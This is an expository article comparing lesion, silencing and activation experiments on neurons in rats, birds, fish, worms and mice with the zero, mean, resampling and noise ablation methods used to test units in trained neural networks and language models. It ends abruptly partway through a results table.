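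In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex with light, too weakly to produce visible movements at rest, and this also disrupted the skill. They concluded that sudden changes in motor cortex activity probably interfere with other areas that carry out the skill. But nobody had mapped the rats' lever-press circuits well enough to observe this directly, so they turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood.

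In these birds, a region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to control the timing of song. Five birds with Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. When muscimol silenced Nif in five birds, they usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled those of birds without HVC. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug probably hadn't spread into HVC.

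Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours (the time for the loss to shrink to about 37% of its initial size). The birds began to sing again after an average of 1.3 hours, when about two-thirds of the loss would remain at that rate. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but their singing was normal by the second day. HVC's activity during song returned to normal by the third day, and the timing of that activity recovered mostly overnight, when the birds weren't singing.

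An area can recover without practice if its neurons lower their firing thresholds. Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it receives 8 from other HVC neurons and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, its input falls to 8 and it stops firing. If its threshold then drops to 7, the input from other HVC neurons is enough to make it fire again. Many neurons make adjustments like this, known as homeostatic regulation, when their activity stays unusually low.

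Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons activates the next. Removing the input from Nif slowed the chain and often stopped it early, and letting the neurons adjust restored it. Songs also slowed and broke off early after real Nif lesions, then recovered. Otchy and colleagues point out that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

A brain area is called *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour depends on its activity in the short term but not on any information it supplies. An *instructive* area contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. In these experiments, Nif was permissive for song, and the motor cortex appears to have been permissive for the trained lever-press routine. Both can be instructive at other times, since young birds need Nif to learn songs by imitation and rats need the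 motor cortex to learn the routine.

The distinction complicates tests of necessity. Such tests should leave the rest of the system unchanged, but silencing Nif also changes HVC. Even a brief deficit satisfies Parker and Newsome's removal condition, so Nif would meet it even though adult song doesn't depend on information from Nif. Ablating units in an artificial network is also abrupt, and the network cannot adjust unless researchers retrain it.

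Temporary and permanent disruption of the same brain area can have opposite effects. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes studies of the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. People with permanent damage there had more difficulty suppressing eye movements, but temporarily disrupting the area with magnetic pulses made people better at suppressing them.

### Weighing the two explanations

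The table compares the experiments on the motor cortex of trained animals.

| Study | Skill | Intervention | Time before testing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawai and colleagues | Timed lever presses | Lesion | 5 to 10 days | None found |
| Otchy and colleagues | Timed lever presses | Muscimol | 1.5 hours | Severe disruption |
| Guo and colleagues | Reaching for food | Light | None | Reach usually blocked |
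| Takashima and colleagues | Grasping food | Killing some layer 2/3 neurons | 2 weeks | 42% drop in performance |

The two lever-press experiments tested the same skill, so the kind of intervention must explain their different results. It could also explain some of what Guo and colleagues found. Grooming and licking continued while light silenced the cortex, so the silencing did not disable movement in general, but it might have deprived a deeper circuit of the excitation it needed to produce the learned reach.

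The grasping deficit is harder to explain this way, because two weeks is much longer than HVC needed to recover. Guo and colleagues also mention earlier work in which longer-lasting disruption of the cortex impaired reaching and grasping. The motor cortex therefore probably contributes to these skills, although brief silencing may exaggerate how much.

Takashima and colleagues' result is also ambiguous, because killing some layer 2/3 neurons leaves the layer 5 neurons alive, and their disturbed activity might interfere with grasping more than their absence would. Removing the whole motor cortex from rats trained in the same way would test this.

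### Testing for instructive and permissive roles

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023) developed a way to combine brief and sustained silencing in the same animal. They tested it on the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint striped pattern. They measured each mouse's detection threshold, the contrast at which its success rate was halfway between its lowest and highest levels.

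Earlier methods had given conflicting results on whether detection requires V1. Brief silencing severely impaired detection, but mice with V1 lesions recovered much of their performance within ten days. The lesions had also killed many neurons in the visual thalamus, which might have caused the remaining deficit.

The new method used light to silence V1 reversibly in three stages:

1. For six days, the light came on during a third of the trials.
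2. For the next six days, apart from a transition day, it stayed on throughout each session.
3. After another transition day, it again came on during only a third of the trials.

If V1 were permissive, other areas could adjust to its absence during the second stage, and brief silencing should no longer affect the mice in the third. If V1 normally supplies the visual information, the mice might learn to use another source during the second stage but return to V1 once it was available again. Brief silencing would then impair them once more.

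In the thirteen mice that completed the experiment, brief silencing sharply raised thresholds at first, but on the first full day of sustained silencing the mice did about as well as they had without the light. When brief silencing resumed, the deficit returned on the first day. Quintana and colleagues concluded that V1 is the mice's default source of visual information for this task, although other areas can take over.

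A figure caption in the paper gives p-values for the first day of sustained silencing that would imply no recovery, which contradicts the main text. These values closely match those for the preceding transition day, so this may be a copying error. By the sixth day, thresholds did not differ significantly from those on later trials without the light.

Quintana and colleagues also considered whether other areas might have adjusted to the loss of V1 during each session and then reverted overnight. If so, the mice should have done badly at the start of each new session. But their success rate early in a session was similar to that at the end of the previous one, so this explanation is unlikely.

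The method could still misclassify an area if other areas need many hours to adjust to its absence. The light was on for an average of 57 minutes a day. At the rate of recovery in HVC, only about 24% of the lost activity would return in that time, and the adjustment could then fade over the next 23 hours. The animal might never recover during the second stage, so a permissive area would look indispensable. The absence of a deficit in the third stage would also be ambiguous, because either the animal had permanently learned to use another area or its other areas had adjusted.

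The silencing was also incomplete. Recordings showed that sustained light reduced V1 activity by an average of 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the weak signals that remained. The recovery after V1 lesions makes it more likely that other areas were at least partly responsible. It also means that V1 doesn't meet Otchy and colleagues' strict definition of an instructive area and is better described as the default source of the information, because the mouse can get it elsewhere.

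### Neurons that signal success and failure

In *Cell-Type-Specific Outcome Representation in the Primary Motor Cortex* (2020), Levy, Lavzin and colleagues found that just after a mouse reaches, one group of layer 2/3 neurons in its motor cortex signals success and another signals failure. The preprint of the same study (Lavzin, Levy and colleagues, 2020) describes prolonged responses after the trials. The responses developed with training and didn't depend on the reward or on the details of the movement.

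These neurons track success in the most literal sense, but their response begins after a reach has succeeded, which rules out the simplest causal role, helping that reach succeed. If an experimenter silenced the neurons only after each reach, the result of that reach would stay the same, however well their activity matched it.

The signals could still affect later attempts. Some layer 5 neurons carry a trace of the previous outcome at the start of the next trial. Adam Hantman, one of the researchers, suggests in an article from the Janelia research campus that after a poor attempt, the responses prompt downstream neurons to carry out the next one differently.

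Lavzin and colleagues used light to disrupt activity in the cortex and found that mice needed cortical activity between trials to learn new task requirements. This result concerns cortical activity in general, so it doesn't establish that the success and failure neurons were responsible for the learning.

Takashima and colleagues found that killing layer 2/3 neurons impaired a grasp that rats had already mastered. They killed neurons regardless of what those neurons signalled, so the experiment doesn't show that neurons that track success help to carry out a learned movement. The deficit could have come entirely from other cells in the same layer, such as those active during the grasp.

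Other neurons might signal the outcome early enough to affect it. *Differential motor neuron activity in rats during successful and failed grasping* reports that about half of the neurons recorded in the motor cortex changed their firing in the same way whether or not the rat succeeded. Others fired differently on successful and failed trials, and the paper suggests that such activity could help anticipate the outcome. Those neurons might contribute to success, but they might also fire differently because failed and successful grasps involve different movements.

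Researchers could test whether the neurons found by Levy and colleagues serve learning or execution by silencing only those cells after each reach. Some mice would repeat a familiar reach, and others would adapt to a new pellet position. If the neurons serve only new learning, silencing them should make it harder to adapt to the new position but should not affect the familiar reach. A gradual decline in the familiar reach would suggest that the signals also help maintain a skill, a possibility that Levy and colleagues raise.

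## Removing individually chosen neurons in animals

Muscimol silences neurons regardless of what they signal, and lesions are no more selective. If performance falls, the cause could be the loss of success-tracking neurons or the loss of their neighbours. To tell which, an experimenter has to target individual cells. This is easiest in animals such as worms and fish, where some neurons are distinctive enough for researchers to find the same cell in every individual.

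### Tests for a command neuron

In the 1970s, many biologists called a cell a command neuron if stimulating it evoked a behaviour, whether or not the animal normally used the cell for that purpose. *The command neuron concept*, which Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss published in 1978, proposed three tests for a stricter definition:

1. Record the neuron while the animal receives a particular stimulus and performs a well-specified behaviour, to establish how the neuron normally fires.
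2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the behaviour.
3. Make the neuron fire in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour follows.

This removal test is much harder to pass than Parker and Newsome's, which any measurable deficit satisfies. The requirement for a normal firing pattern also excludes cells that evoke a behaviour only when an experimenter stimulates them unusually strongly. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990), in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, recalled that people had generally used the term "command neuron" without regard to function, even though it implied one.

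Some groups of neurons might pass the tests only as a whole. Kupfermann and Weiss called such a group a command system. Within it, a "command element" produces part of the behaviour when it fires alone. A "modulatory element" only changes the behaviour that other members produce, so an experimenter who only activated cells one at a time would miss it.

### Killing single neurons in worms and fish

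The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and moves away when touched. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) traced the connections among six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (cells that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons in electron microscope images. They then killed the precursors of chosen cells with a laser and observed how the worms behaved. Signals from a touch near the tail had one route, through interneurons called PVC, and signals from a touch near the head had two routes, through AVD and AVB. In *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Wicks and Rankin (1995) killed neurons in the same circuit and tested how worms responded to a tap, with results that generally agreed with the earlier ones.

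Fish have a pair of giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the brain. Each cell's axon, the fibre that carries its spikes, crosses to the other side of the body, where a single spike makes the muscles contract. This bends the fish sharply and starts an escape. For decades, the cells seemed dispensable. *The archerfish predictive C-start* cites eight studies in which fish still made at least some escapes that were just as fast after researchers ablated the cells.

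Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*, found that the earlier ablations had probably been incomplete. They destroyed the body of one Mauthner cell in five-day-old zebrafish with a two-photon laser, which affects tissue mainly at its focal point. They then tested each fish's escapes repeatedly while checking how much of the axon was left. The axon outlasted the cell body, and as long as its initial segment (the stretch nearest the cell body) survived, the fish could still escape quickly, though they responded less often. Once that segment was gone, fast escapes towards the affected side stopped completely, with none among the 100 escapes recorded from 15 fish.

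Each fish still had one intact Mauthner cell, which served as a control. Escapes that could use the intact cell were as fast and as frequent as those of untreated siblings, so the laser had not made the fish sluggish overall. Five months later, 13 adult fish were still slower and less likely to escape towards the affected side.

Hecker and colleagues tested whether a delay of a few milliseconds affects survival, which some biologists had denied. They put four young zebrafish without either Mauthner cell in a tank with four untreated ones and a hungry damselfly nymph, a natural predator. Across 11 such groups, the nymphs caught significantly more fish without Mauthner cells than untreated fish over seven hours. In 13 other groups, the treated fish had lost two neurons in the cerebellum instead, and the nymphs caught them no more often than untreated fish.

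A single Mauthner cell is therefore necessary for fast escapes to one side, but the fish could still escape without it by making slower turns. Whether the cell passes Kupfermann and Weiss's removal test depends on whether the behaviour is defined as fast escape or as escape in general. *High-resolution mapping of injury-site dependent functional recovery in a single axon*, by Hecker, Anger and colleagues, later showed that an injured Mauthner axon sometimes regrows and that its function returns within days of regrowth. This makes it even less likely that the deficit came from damage to other cells.

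The earlier null results show that an ablation can mislead when part of the cell keeps working. Hecker and colleagues point to a similar case in the retina. Laser ablation had suggested that the retina could detect the direction of motion without starburst amacrine cells, but removing the cells completely by genetic means impaired direction processing.

The Mauthner cell was an obvious candidate because of its size and connections. Choosing neurons for their activity is less reliable. According to the Max Delbrück Center (2018), the researcher Vladimirov expected to find a "master switch" for one kind of swimming in the most active regions of the zebrafish brain. Turning off highly active regions changed the length and strength of the swimming movements but did not stop them, and neurons elsewhere became more active.

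### Activating place cells in mice

In mammals, researchers usually have to choose cells by their recorded responses. They can use a virus to make neurons produce two proteins, one that glows when the neuron is active and one that makes it fire in response to light. A microscope records the glow, and a hologram splits a two-photon laser beam into many spots, each aimed at a chosen cell.

*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) used this method on place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Mice ran on a wheel to move along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, they had to spend three seconds in a reward zone near the end and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. The mice succeeded on 61% of trials before any stimulation.

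In an average session, Robinson and colleagues recorded from 605 neurons, of which 141 were place cells. About 49 of these fired across most of the reward zone. The researchers activated cells from this group for one second whenever the mouse reached a point about halfway along the track, well before the reward zone. An average of 15 cells responded, and the mice licked more there. In other sessions, they activated place cells for the start of the track, neurons that were not place cells, or no neurons at all.

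| Cells activated | Sessions | Mice | Licking around the stimulation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | 12 | 8 | Increased |
| Start-zone place cells | 9 | 7 | No increase |
| Neurons that were not place cells | 10 | 6 | No increase |
| None | 12 | 9 | No increase |

More neurons responded when the researchers activated non-place cells than when they activated place cells, so general excitation can't explain the extra licking. Activating start-zone cells made the mice run past the reward zone more often than activating reward-zone cells did, as if they had not yet reached it. Each group of place cells therefore affected behaviour in a way that matched the location it signalled.

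Activation did not improve performance. The extra licks came in the wrong place, and activating reward-zone cells led to more failed trials than activating start-zone cells. The mice also licked less in the reward zone.

These results do not meet Kupfermann and Weiss's test for sufficiency. The laser evoked less activity in each cell than the cell normally produced, so it did not reproduce the natural pattern. Mice normally stop and lick in the reward zone. Stimulation increased their licking but did not significantly change their average speed around the stimulation point. In Kupfermann and Weiss's terms, the place cells look more like command elements than a complete command system.

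It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the 15 cells. Robinson and colleagues think the laser probably activated some neurons outside the plane they were imaging. Activating place cells also suppressed other place cells that would normally have been active, so the mice may have responded partly to the loss of the usual signal. The results are good evidence that place cells can influence behaviour, but they don't show that a mouse would perform worse without these cells, because the researchers only activated neurons.

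### The limits of activation

Animals can learn to respond to neurons that had no particular role in the task before the experiment. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes mice that learned to report when a laser activated arbitrary groups of neurons in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. The number they needed fell with training. If arbitrary neurons can guide a trained response, showing that chosen neurons can do so is weak evidence that the animal normally uses them.

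Robinson and colleagues' result is stronger than this, because they never rewarded the mice for responding to the laser. The mice did learn something from it, though, since they began to slow down before the stimulation point as the session went on.

An experimenter may also activate far fewer neurons than end up producing the behaviour. Some neurons in visual cortex can set off a whole group of cells that usually fire together, and Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) tested whether activating these "pattern completion" neurons changes how mice perform a visual task. *The emergence of molecular systems neuroscience* describes research on such groups in which manipulating as few as two neurons affected both the network and behaviour. Those two neurons could have recruited many others, so it would be misleading to say that the behaviour needs only two.

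A failure to evoke behaviour is equally hard to interpret. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that a brain area can be necessary for a behaviour even if activating it doesn't produce that behaviour. The same applies to the neurons that were not place cells in Robinson and colleagues' control sessions. Activating them didn't make mice lick, but the mice might still need them to find the reward zone.

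### Silencing chosen cells

To test necessity, researchers have to silence the chosen cells. Forli, Vecchia and colleagues (2018) showed that this is technically possible in *Two-Photon Bidirectional Control and Imaging of Neuronal Excitability with High Spatial Resolution*, where they used patterned two-photon light to excite and inhibit neurons in the cortex of living mice. But most behavioural experiments that target individual cells activate them. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* notes that few studies have recorded from the hippocampus while manipulating single cells there, and the two it describes in detail both used light to activate place cells.

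Silencing a few cells is also less likely to have a visible effect than activating them. Suppose later brain areas add up the activity of 1,000 reward-zone cells that contribute equally. Silencing 15 of them while the mouse is in the reward zone removes only 1.5% of the total. Halfway along the track, perhaps only 30 of the 1,000 would be active, so activating 15 more would raise the total by 50%. So even if a mouse relies on the whole population, activating 15 cells might make it lick, while silencing the same 15 might not affect its performance.

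One way round this is to tag a larger group of cells by their activity and silence them together. In *Tagging active neurons by soma-targeted Cal-Light*, researchers used a method that labels neurons if they are active while blue light is on. They used it in mice that were pressing a lever for water, and the labelled cells then produced a protein that let yellow light silence them. When the yellow light was flashing, the mice pressed the lever less and took longer to reach 250 presses. Their behaviour returned to normal the next day.

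In control mice, the labelled cells produced a fluorescent protein instead of the silencing one, and yellow light had no effect, so the light alone did not cause the deficit. But silencing the same number of unlabelled neurons might also have disrupted behaviour, so the deficit may not have been specific to cells that had been active during lever pressing. The method also labelled cells for being active, whatever they signalled, so the experiment did not test success-tracking neurons in particular. And since the silencing was sudden, part of the deficit could have been an off-target effect, like the one that muscimol caused in the motor cortex of trained rats.

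### Ablating sound-responsive cells in mice

Killing neurons lets researchers see whether others take over. Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, killed neurons in the auditory cortex of mice. They played 34 short sounds ten times each and recorded how thousands of neurons in layer 2/3 responded. About 10% to 14% of the neurons responded to the sounds on a given day.

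Noda and colleagues used these recordings to map how similar the neurons' responses to different sounds were. For each pair of sounds, they calculated the correlation between the two patterns of activity across the population. They also compared responses to repeated presentations of the same sound to measure how reliable the responses were.

They then used a two-photon laser to kill an average of 34 strongly responsive neurons in each of ten mice. This was about 3% of the neurons they had imaged, but probably about a quarter of those that responded to sound. In ten other mice, they killed a similar number of unresponsive neurons, and nine mice had a sham procedure.

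The day after the responsive neurons died, correlations across the map had fallen. The analysis excluded the dead neurons on every day, including those before the ablation, so the fall reflects a change in the survivors. Their responses had become less reliable and more narrowly tuned. Killing unresponsive neurons left the map largely unchanged. This is evidence that responsive neurons matter more to the local network than the same number of unresponsive neighbours.

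The map recovered within three days, mainly because previously unresponsive neurons began responding to sounds. Many of them developed preferences similar to those of the strongly responsive neurons recorded before the ablation. Neurons that had responded before the ablation became more likely to stop responding. Noda and colleagues suggest that inhibition had kept some of the unresponsive neurons from responding, and that the loss of their neighbours gradually removed this inhibition.

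The map took longer to recover when Noda and colleagues killed inhibitory neurons in another six mice. It remained disturbed for more than five days, even though some of those neurons had not responded to sounds. A neuron's type can therefore matter as much as its selectivity for predicting the effect of its loss.

The Mauthner cell's function had not returned after five months, while the cortical map recovered in three days. One likely reason is that the auditory cortex has many silent neurons that can take on the lost preferences, whereas a fish has no spare neuron with a comparable axon.

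Neurons in the auditory cortex also change which sounds they respond to without any damage. In the mice that had the sham procedure, the map stayed stable over two weeks while individual neurons gained and lost responses to particular sounds. A neuron labelled on one day may no longer fit that label a week later. Experimenters therefore have to ablate neurons soon after recording them and test behaviour soon after the ablation, before other neurons take over their function.

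Noda and colleagues' mice only listened to sounds, so the study did not test behaviour. Earlier work linked this kind of map to how mice generalise from one sound to another, so disturbing the map might have briefly made them worse at telling sounds apart. But the mice might also have coped well with a less reliable map. In that case, the 34 neurons would have been necessary for the normal pattern of activity but not for any skill.

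## How units are removed from a trained network

In a trained network, researchers can remove exactly the units they recorded, without damaging neighbouring units and before other units can compensate. But they have to replace each unit's activation with some value, and whether a unit seems necessary can depend on the value they choose.

Unit i has activation aᵢ(t) on a text t, and removing the unit means replacing this activation with ãᵢ(t). The layer's output is a sum of terms aᵢvᵢ, so the replacement changes that output by (ãᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t))vᵢ. The table lists the four usual replacements. In it, āᵢ is the unit's average activation over a set of texts, t′ is another text, and ε is a random number with mean zero.

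| Intervention | Replacement | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −aᵢ(t)vᵢ |
| Mean ablation | āᵢ | (āᵢ − aᵢ(t))vᵢ |
| Resampling | aᵢ(t′) | (aᵢ(t′) − aᵢ(t))vᵢ |
| Noise | aᵢ(t) + ε | εvᵢ |

### Zero ablation and constant offsets

Zero ablation tests how the network performs without anything a unit adds, including any constant amount it adds on every text. Later layers may rely on this constant even though it carries no information about the task.

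Suppose a network chooses between two equally common labels using the score

logit = x + a − 5.

The input x is 1 for the first label and −1 for the second, and the network picks the first label if the logit is positive. The activation a is 4.9 half the time and 5.1 the other half, whatever the label.

| Intervention on a | Logit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | x − 0.1 or x + 0.1 | 100% |
| Mean ablation (a = 5) | x | 100% |
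| Resampling | x − 0.1 or x + 0.1 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | x − 5 | 50% |

After zero ablation the logit is always −4 or −6, so the network picks the second label every time. All the information about the label is still in x, but the network has lost a constant it relied on. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that fixing a unit at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the next layer's bias terms, the constants which that layer adds to its inputs. Here, both ablations remove a, but mean ablation also changes the −5 to 0, while zero ablation keeps the −5, which was there only to cancel a.

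This mistake would be easy to make with a skill neuron. Suppose a is always 5.1 for the first label and 4.9 for the second, so it now predicts the label perfectly. Its signal only moves the logit from ±1 to ±1.1, so mean ablation leaves accuracy at 100%. Zeroing a, however, reduces accuracy to chance, which looks like strong evidence that the skill depends on the signal.

Setting an activation to zero can harm a language model far more than setting it to its mean. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in LLaMA2-7B, where a few entries in the hidden states have values in the hundreds or thousands, while a typical entry is about 0.2. Setting four of these entries to zero at a single layer reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means instead left accuracy at 68.94%, even though the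 largest entry normally varied by about 141 from text to text.

Models differ in how fragile they are. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral 7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Mean ablation left perplexity unchanged in both models. Massive activations are entries in the hidden state, not feed-forward units, but zeroing a feed-forward unit with a large average activation could cause the same problem.

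### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over a set of texts, so it tests whether the network needs that activation to vary between texts. The result depends on which texts are averaged. Imagine a unit whose activation is 3 on every arithmetic problem and 0 on all other text. Its mean over arithmetic problems is 3, so replacing its activation with that mean changes nothing on those problems, even if the model depends on the unit to distinguish arithmetic from other text. A mean over ordinary text would be close to zero, so using it would remove the signal.

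A unit's mean activation can also be a value that the unit never takes. In many image networks, a unit's activation is zero whenever its input is negative. If such a unit is zero for 90% of images and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1. Mean ablation then changes the unit's activation on every image, while zero ablation changes it on only one image in ten. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that setting units in image networks to their means did more damage than setting them to zero.

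Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tried replacing each unit's activation with its most common value instead. Mistral 7B normally predicts the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. When they replaced the activations of a random half of its attention units, accuracy fell to 51.3% with the most common values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. The differences are small, probably because most of these units have activations centred on zero. The choice of value matters more for the minority whose activations are centred elsewhere.

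### Resampling from another input

Resampling replaces a unit's activation with one it had on another text. This tests whether the network needs the unit's activation for the current text. The replacement value is natural for the unit, but it can give the rest of the network false information.

Suppose a network's logit is *a*, which is 1 for the first label and −1 for the second. If researchers resample *a* from random texts, accuracy falls to 50%. If they always resample it from a text with the opposite label, accuracy falls to 0%. Both methods remove the correct signal, but the second also replaces it with a consistently wrong one.

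Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(t; a), M(t)).

M(t) is the intact model's output, M(t; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. The test used GPT-2 small, a language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, using the best constant a did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement values rather than the loss of information.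 The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the percentages could differ for single units.

Resampling also changes a unit's activation more than mean ablation does. If the activation has variance σ², the difference between two independent activations has variance 2σ², while the difference between one activation and the mean has variance σ². The typical change is therefore √2, or about 1.4, times as large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compared the two methods on 12 blocks of an image network. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none.

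*The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. The two results can differ a great deal if later layers respond to the unit only above some threshold.

Resampling can also miss a unit, because it only reveals units whose activations differ between the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can reveal components that identify the person, but not a component that signals that the answer is a country, because that signal is the same in both. Similarly, resampling an arithmetic unit from another multiplication problem would leave any general multiplication signal in place, while resampling from a news article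 would remove it along with much else.

### Adding noise

Adding noise to a unit's activation tests how sensitive the network is to errors in it. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the new value still depends on the input. If the noise has the same variance as the activation, half of the new value's variance is still signal. Wang and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every unit, whereas Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's own variance so that it hid a similar share of each unit's signal.

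Unscaled noise can also do harm through a unit that hardly matters. In the network with logit x + a − 5, adding noise ε to a gives

logit = x + a − 5 + ε,

and adding the same noise to x gives exactly the same logit. With a standard deviation of 1, accuracy falls to about 84% either way. The noise therefore does equal damage to the input that carries the label and to the unit that supplies little more than a constant.

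Noise can also disrupt parts of the network that the experimenter didn't mean to test. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted a key word in two ways, either by adding strong noise to the model's internal representation of it or by swapping it for a similar word. They then restored one component at a time to see which mattered. The two methods identified different attention heads. With noise, one head that normally helps GPT-2 small seemed to harm its performance, apparently because the noise had disrupted what the head attended to.

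*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push internal states outside their normal range, which is harmless in some cases and misleading in others. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting the misleading cases. Until such methods are reliable, researchers can repeat an ablation with at least two kinds of replacement value as a simple precaution. If zero ablation causes a large drop in performance and mean ablation doesn't, the network probably needs the unit's average activation and not the variation in its activation across inputs.

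### Controls for a claim of necessity

Removing any large set of units may lower accuracy, so researchers need to know how much damage a random set would do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without chosen set) / accuracy of intact model.

Cavus and colleagues' nine units for factual questions score only about 0.02 on this measure.

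One random set is not enough for a control, because a single draw can exaggerate the effect of removing a block. Kousar and Zia compared removing each block with a random control, at first using one draw per block. In one network, removing three of the blocks seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 percentage points more damage than their controls. With ten draws, the differences shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 points.

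Random units may also be a poor match for the chosen ones. Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of typical activations as a control and found no loss of performance, but changing 0.2 to zero is a far smaller disturbance than changing 2,500 to zero. A fairer control would come from the same layer and change the layer's output by a similar amount, which for a single unit is

|ãᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t)| × ‖vᵢ‖,

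where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the unit's list of output weights. Li and Subramani matched their random sets for size and type of component, but not for activity.

Kousar and Zia controlled for the size of the disturbance. For each block, they calculated the change that mean ablation would make to the network's internal state, shuffled that change among the state's entries, and added the shuffled version instead. This disturbs the network by the same amount at the same place, but the disturbance no longer corresponds to what the block computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing a block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and adding the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Without this control, an experimenter might have attributed the drop to what the blocks compute, when it mostly reflected their position in the network.

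In another image network, removing a block's real output did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled control. Removing any one MambaVision block did so little damage that any difference had to be small. As a share of the total damage, the part that depended on what the blocks computed was about as large in MambaVision as in one of the two comparison networks.

Removing units labelled for another skill tests whether the effect is specific. Li and Subramani identified sets of components for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and measured how removing each set affected every task. With one selection method, removing a task's own attention heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those of another task. Most of these sets would have passed a comparison with random components, but they were not specific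 to their tasks. Sets of individual feed-forward units were much more specific but less consistent across examples. The units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the units selected for any one example.

Researchers also need to test the chosen units on problems they did not use to choose them. Li and Subramani chose components using 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. A test of that size can detect large drops but not small ones. If removing units turns four correct answers into errors and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by two percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

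Removing units can damage a model's general abilities as well as the target skill. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1% of weights in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed most important across languages. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state would fail almost any test, so failing an arithmetic test would not show that the weights served arithmetic. Perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on unrelated tasks are useful measures of general damage.

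Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, combined several of these controls. They looked for features, or patterns of activation, that make a language model assign lower probability to ungrammatical sentences. They tested whether removing such features made ungrammatical sentences more probable, left grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affected the ungrammatical ones more. They compared each result with the effect of removing random features.

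In five of the six models, most of the 13 grammatical phenomena passed the first test. Only one phenomenon, in one model, passed all three tests with statistically significant results. Most of the features that affected ungrammatical sentences also affected grammatical ones, so a study that used only the first test would have reported many more grammar detectors.

### Ablation with and without retraining

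All the ablations described so far leave the rest of the network frozen, but researchers can also remove units and then train the network further. Griffiths and Musolesi (*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, 2026) used both methods to study units that respond to semantic roles, or who did what to whom. "Agent" units respond to whoever performs an action, and "time" units respond to phrases such as "yesterday". The models had to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence.

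In the frozen version, Griffiths and Musolesi trained only a small answering component on top of a pretrained model, then zeroed the chosen units without further training. This tests whether the model needs those units to use the information about roles that it learned in pretraining. In the retrained version, they zeroed the units first and then trained the whole model on the questions, which tests whether it needs the units to learn the task.

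They used the frozen version on two sizes of GPT-2 and scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in this score for questions about the relevant role, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Units zeroed | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
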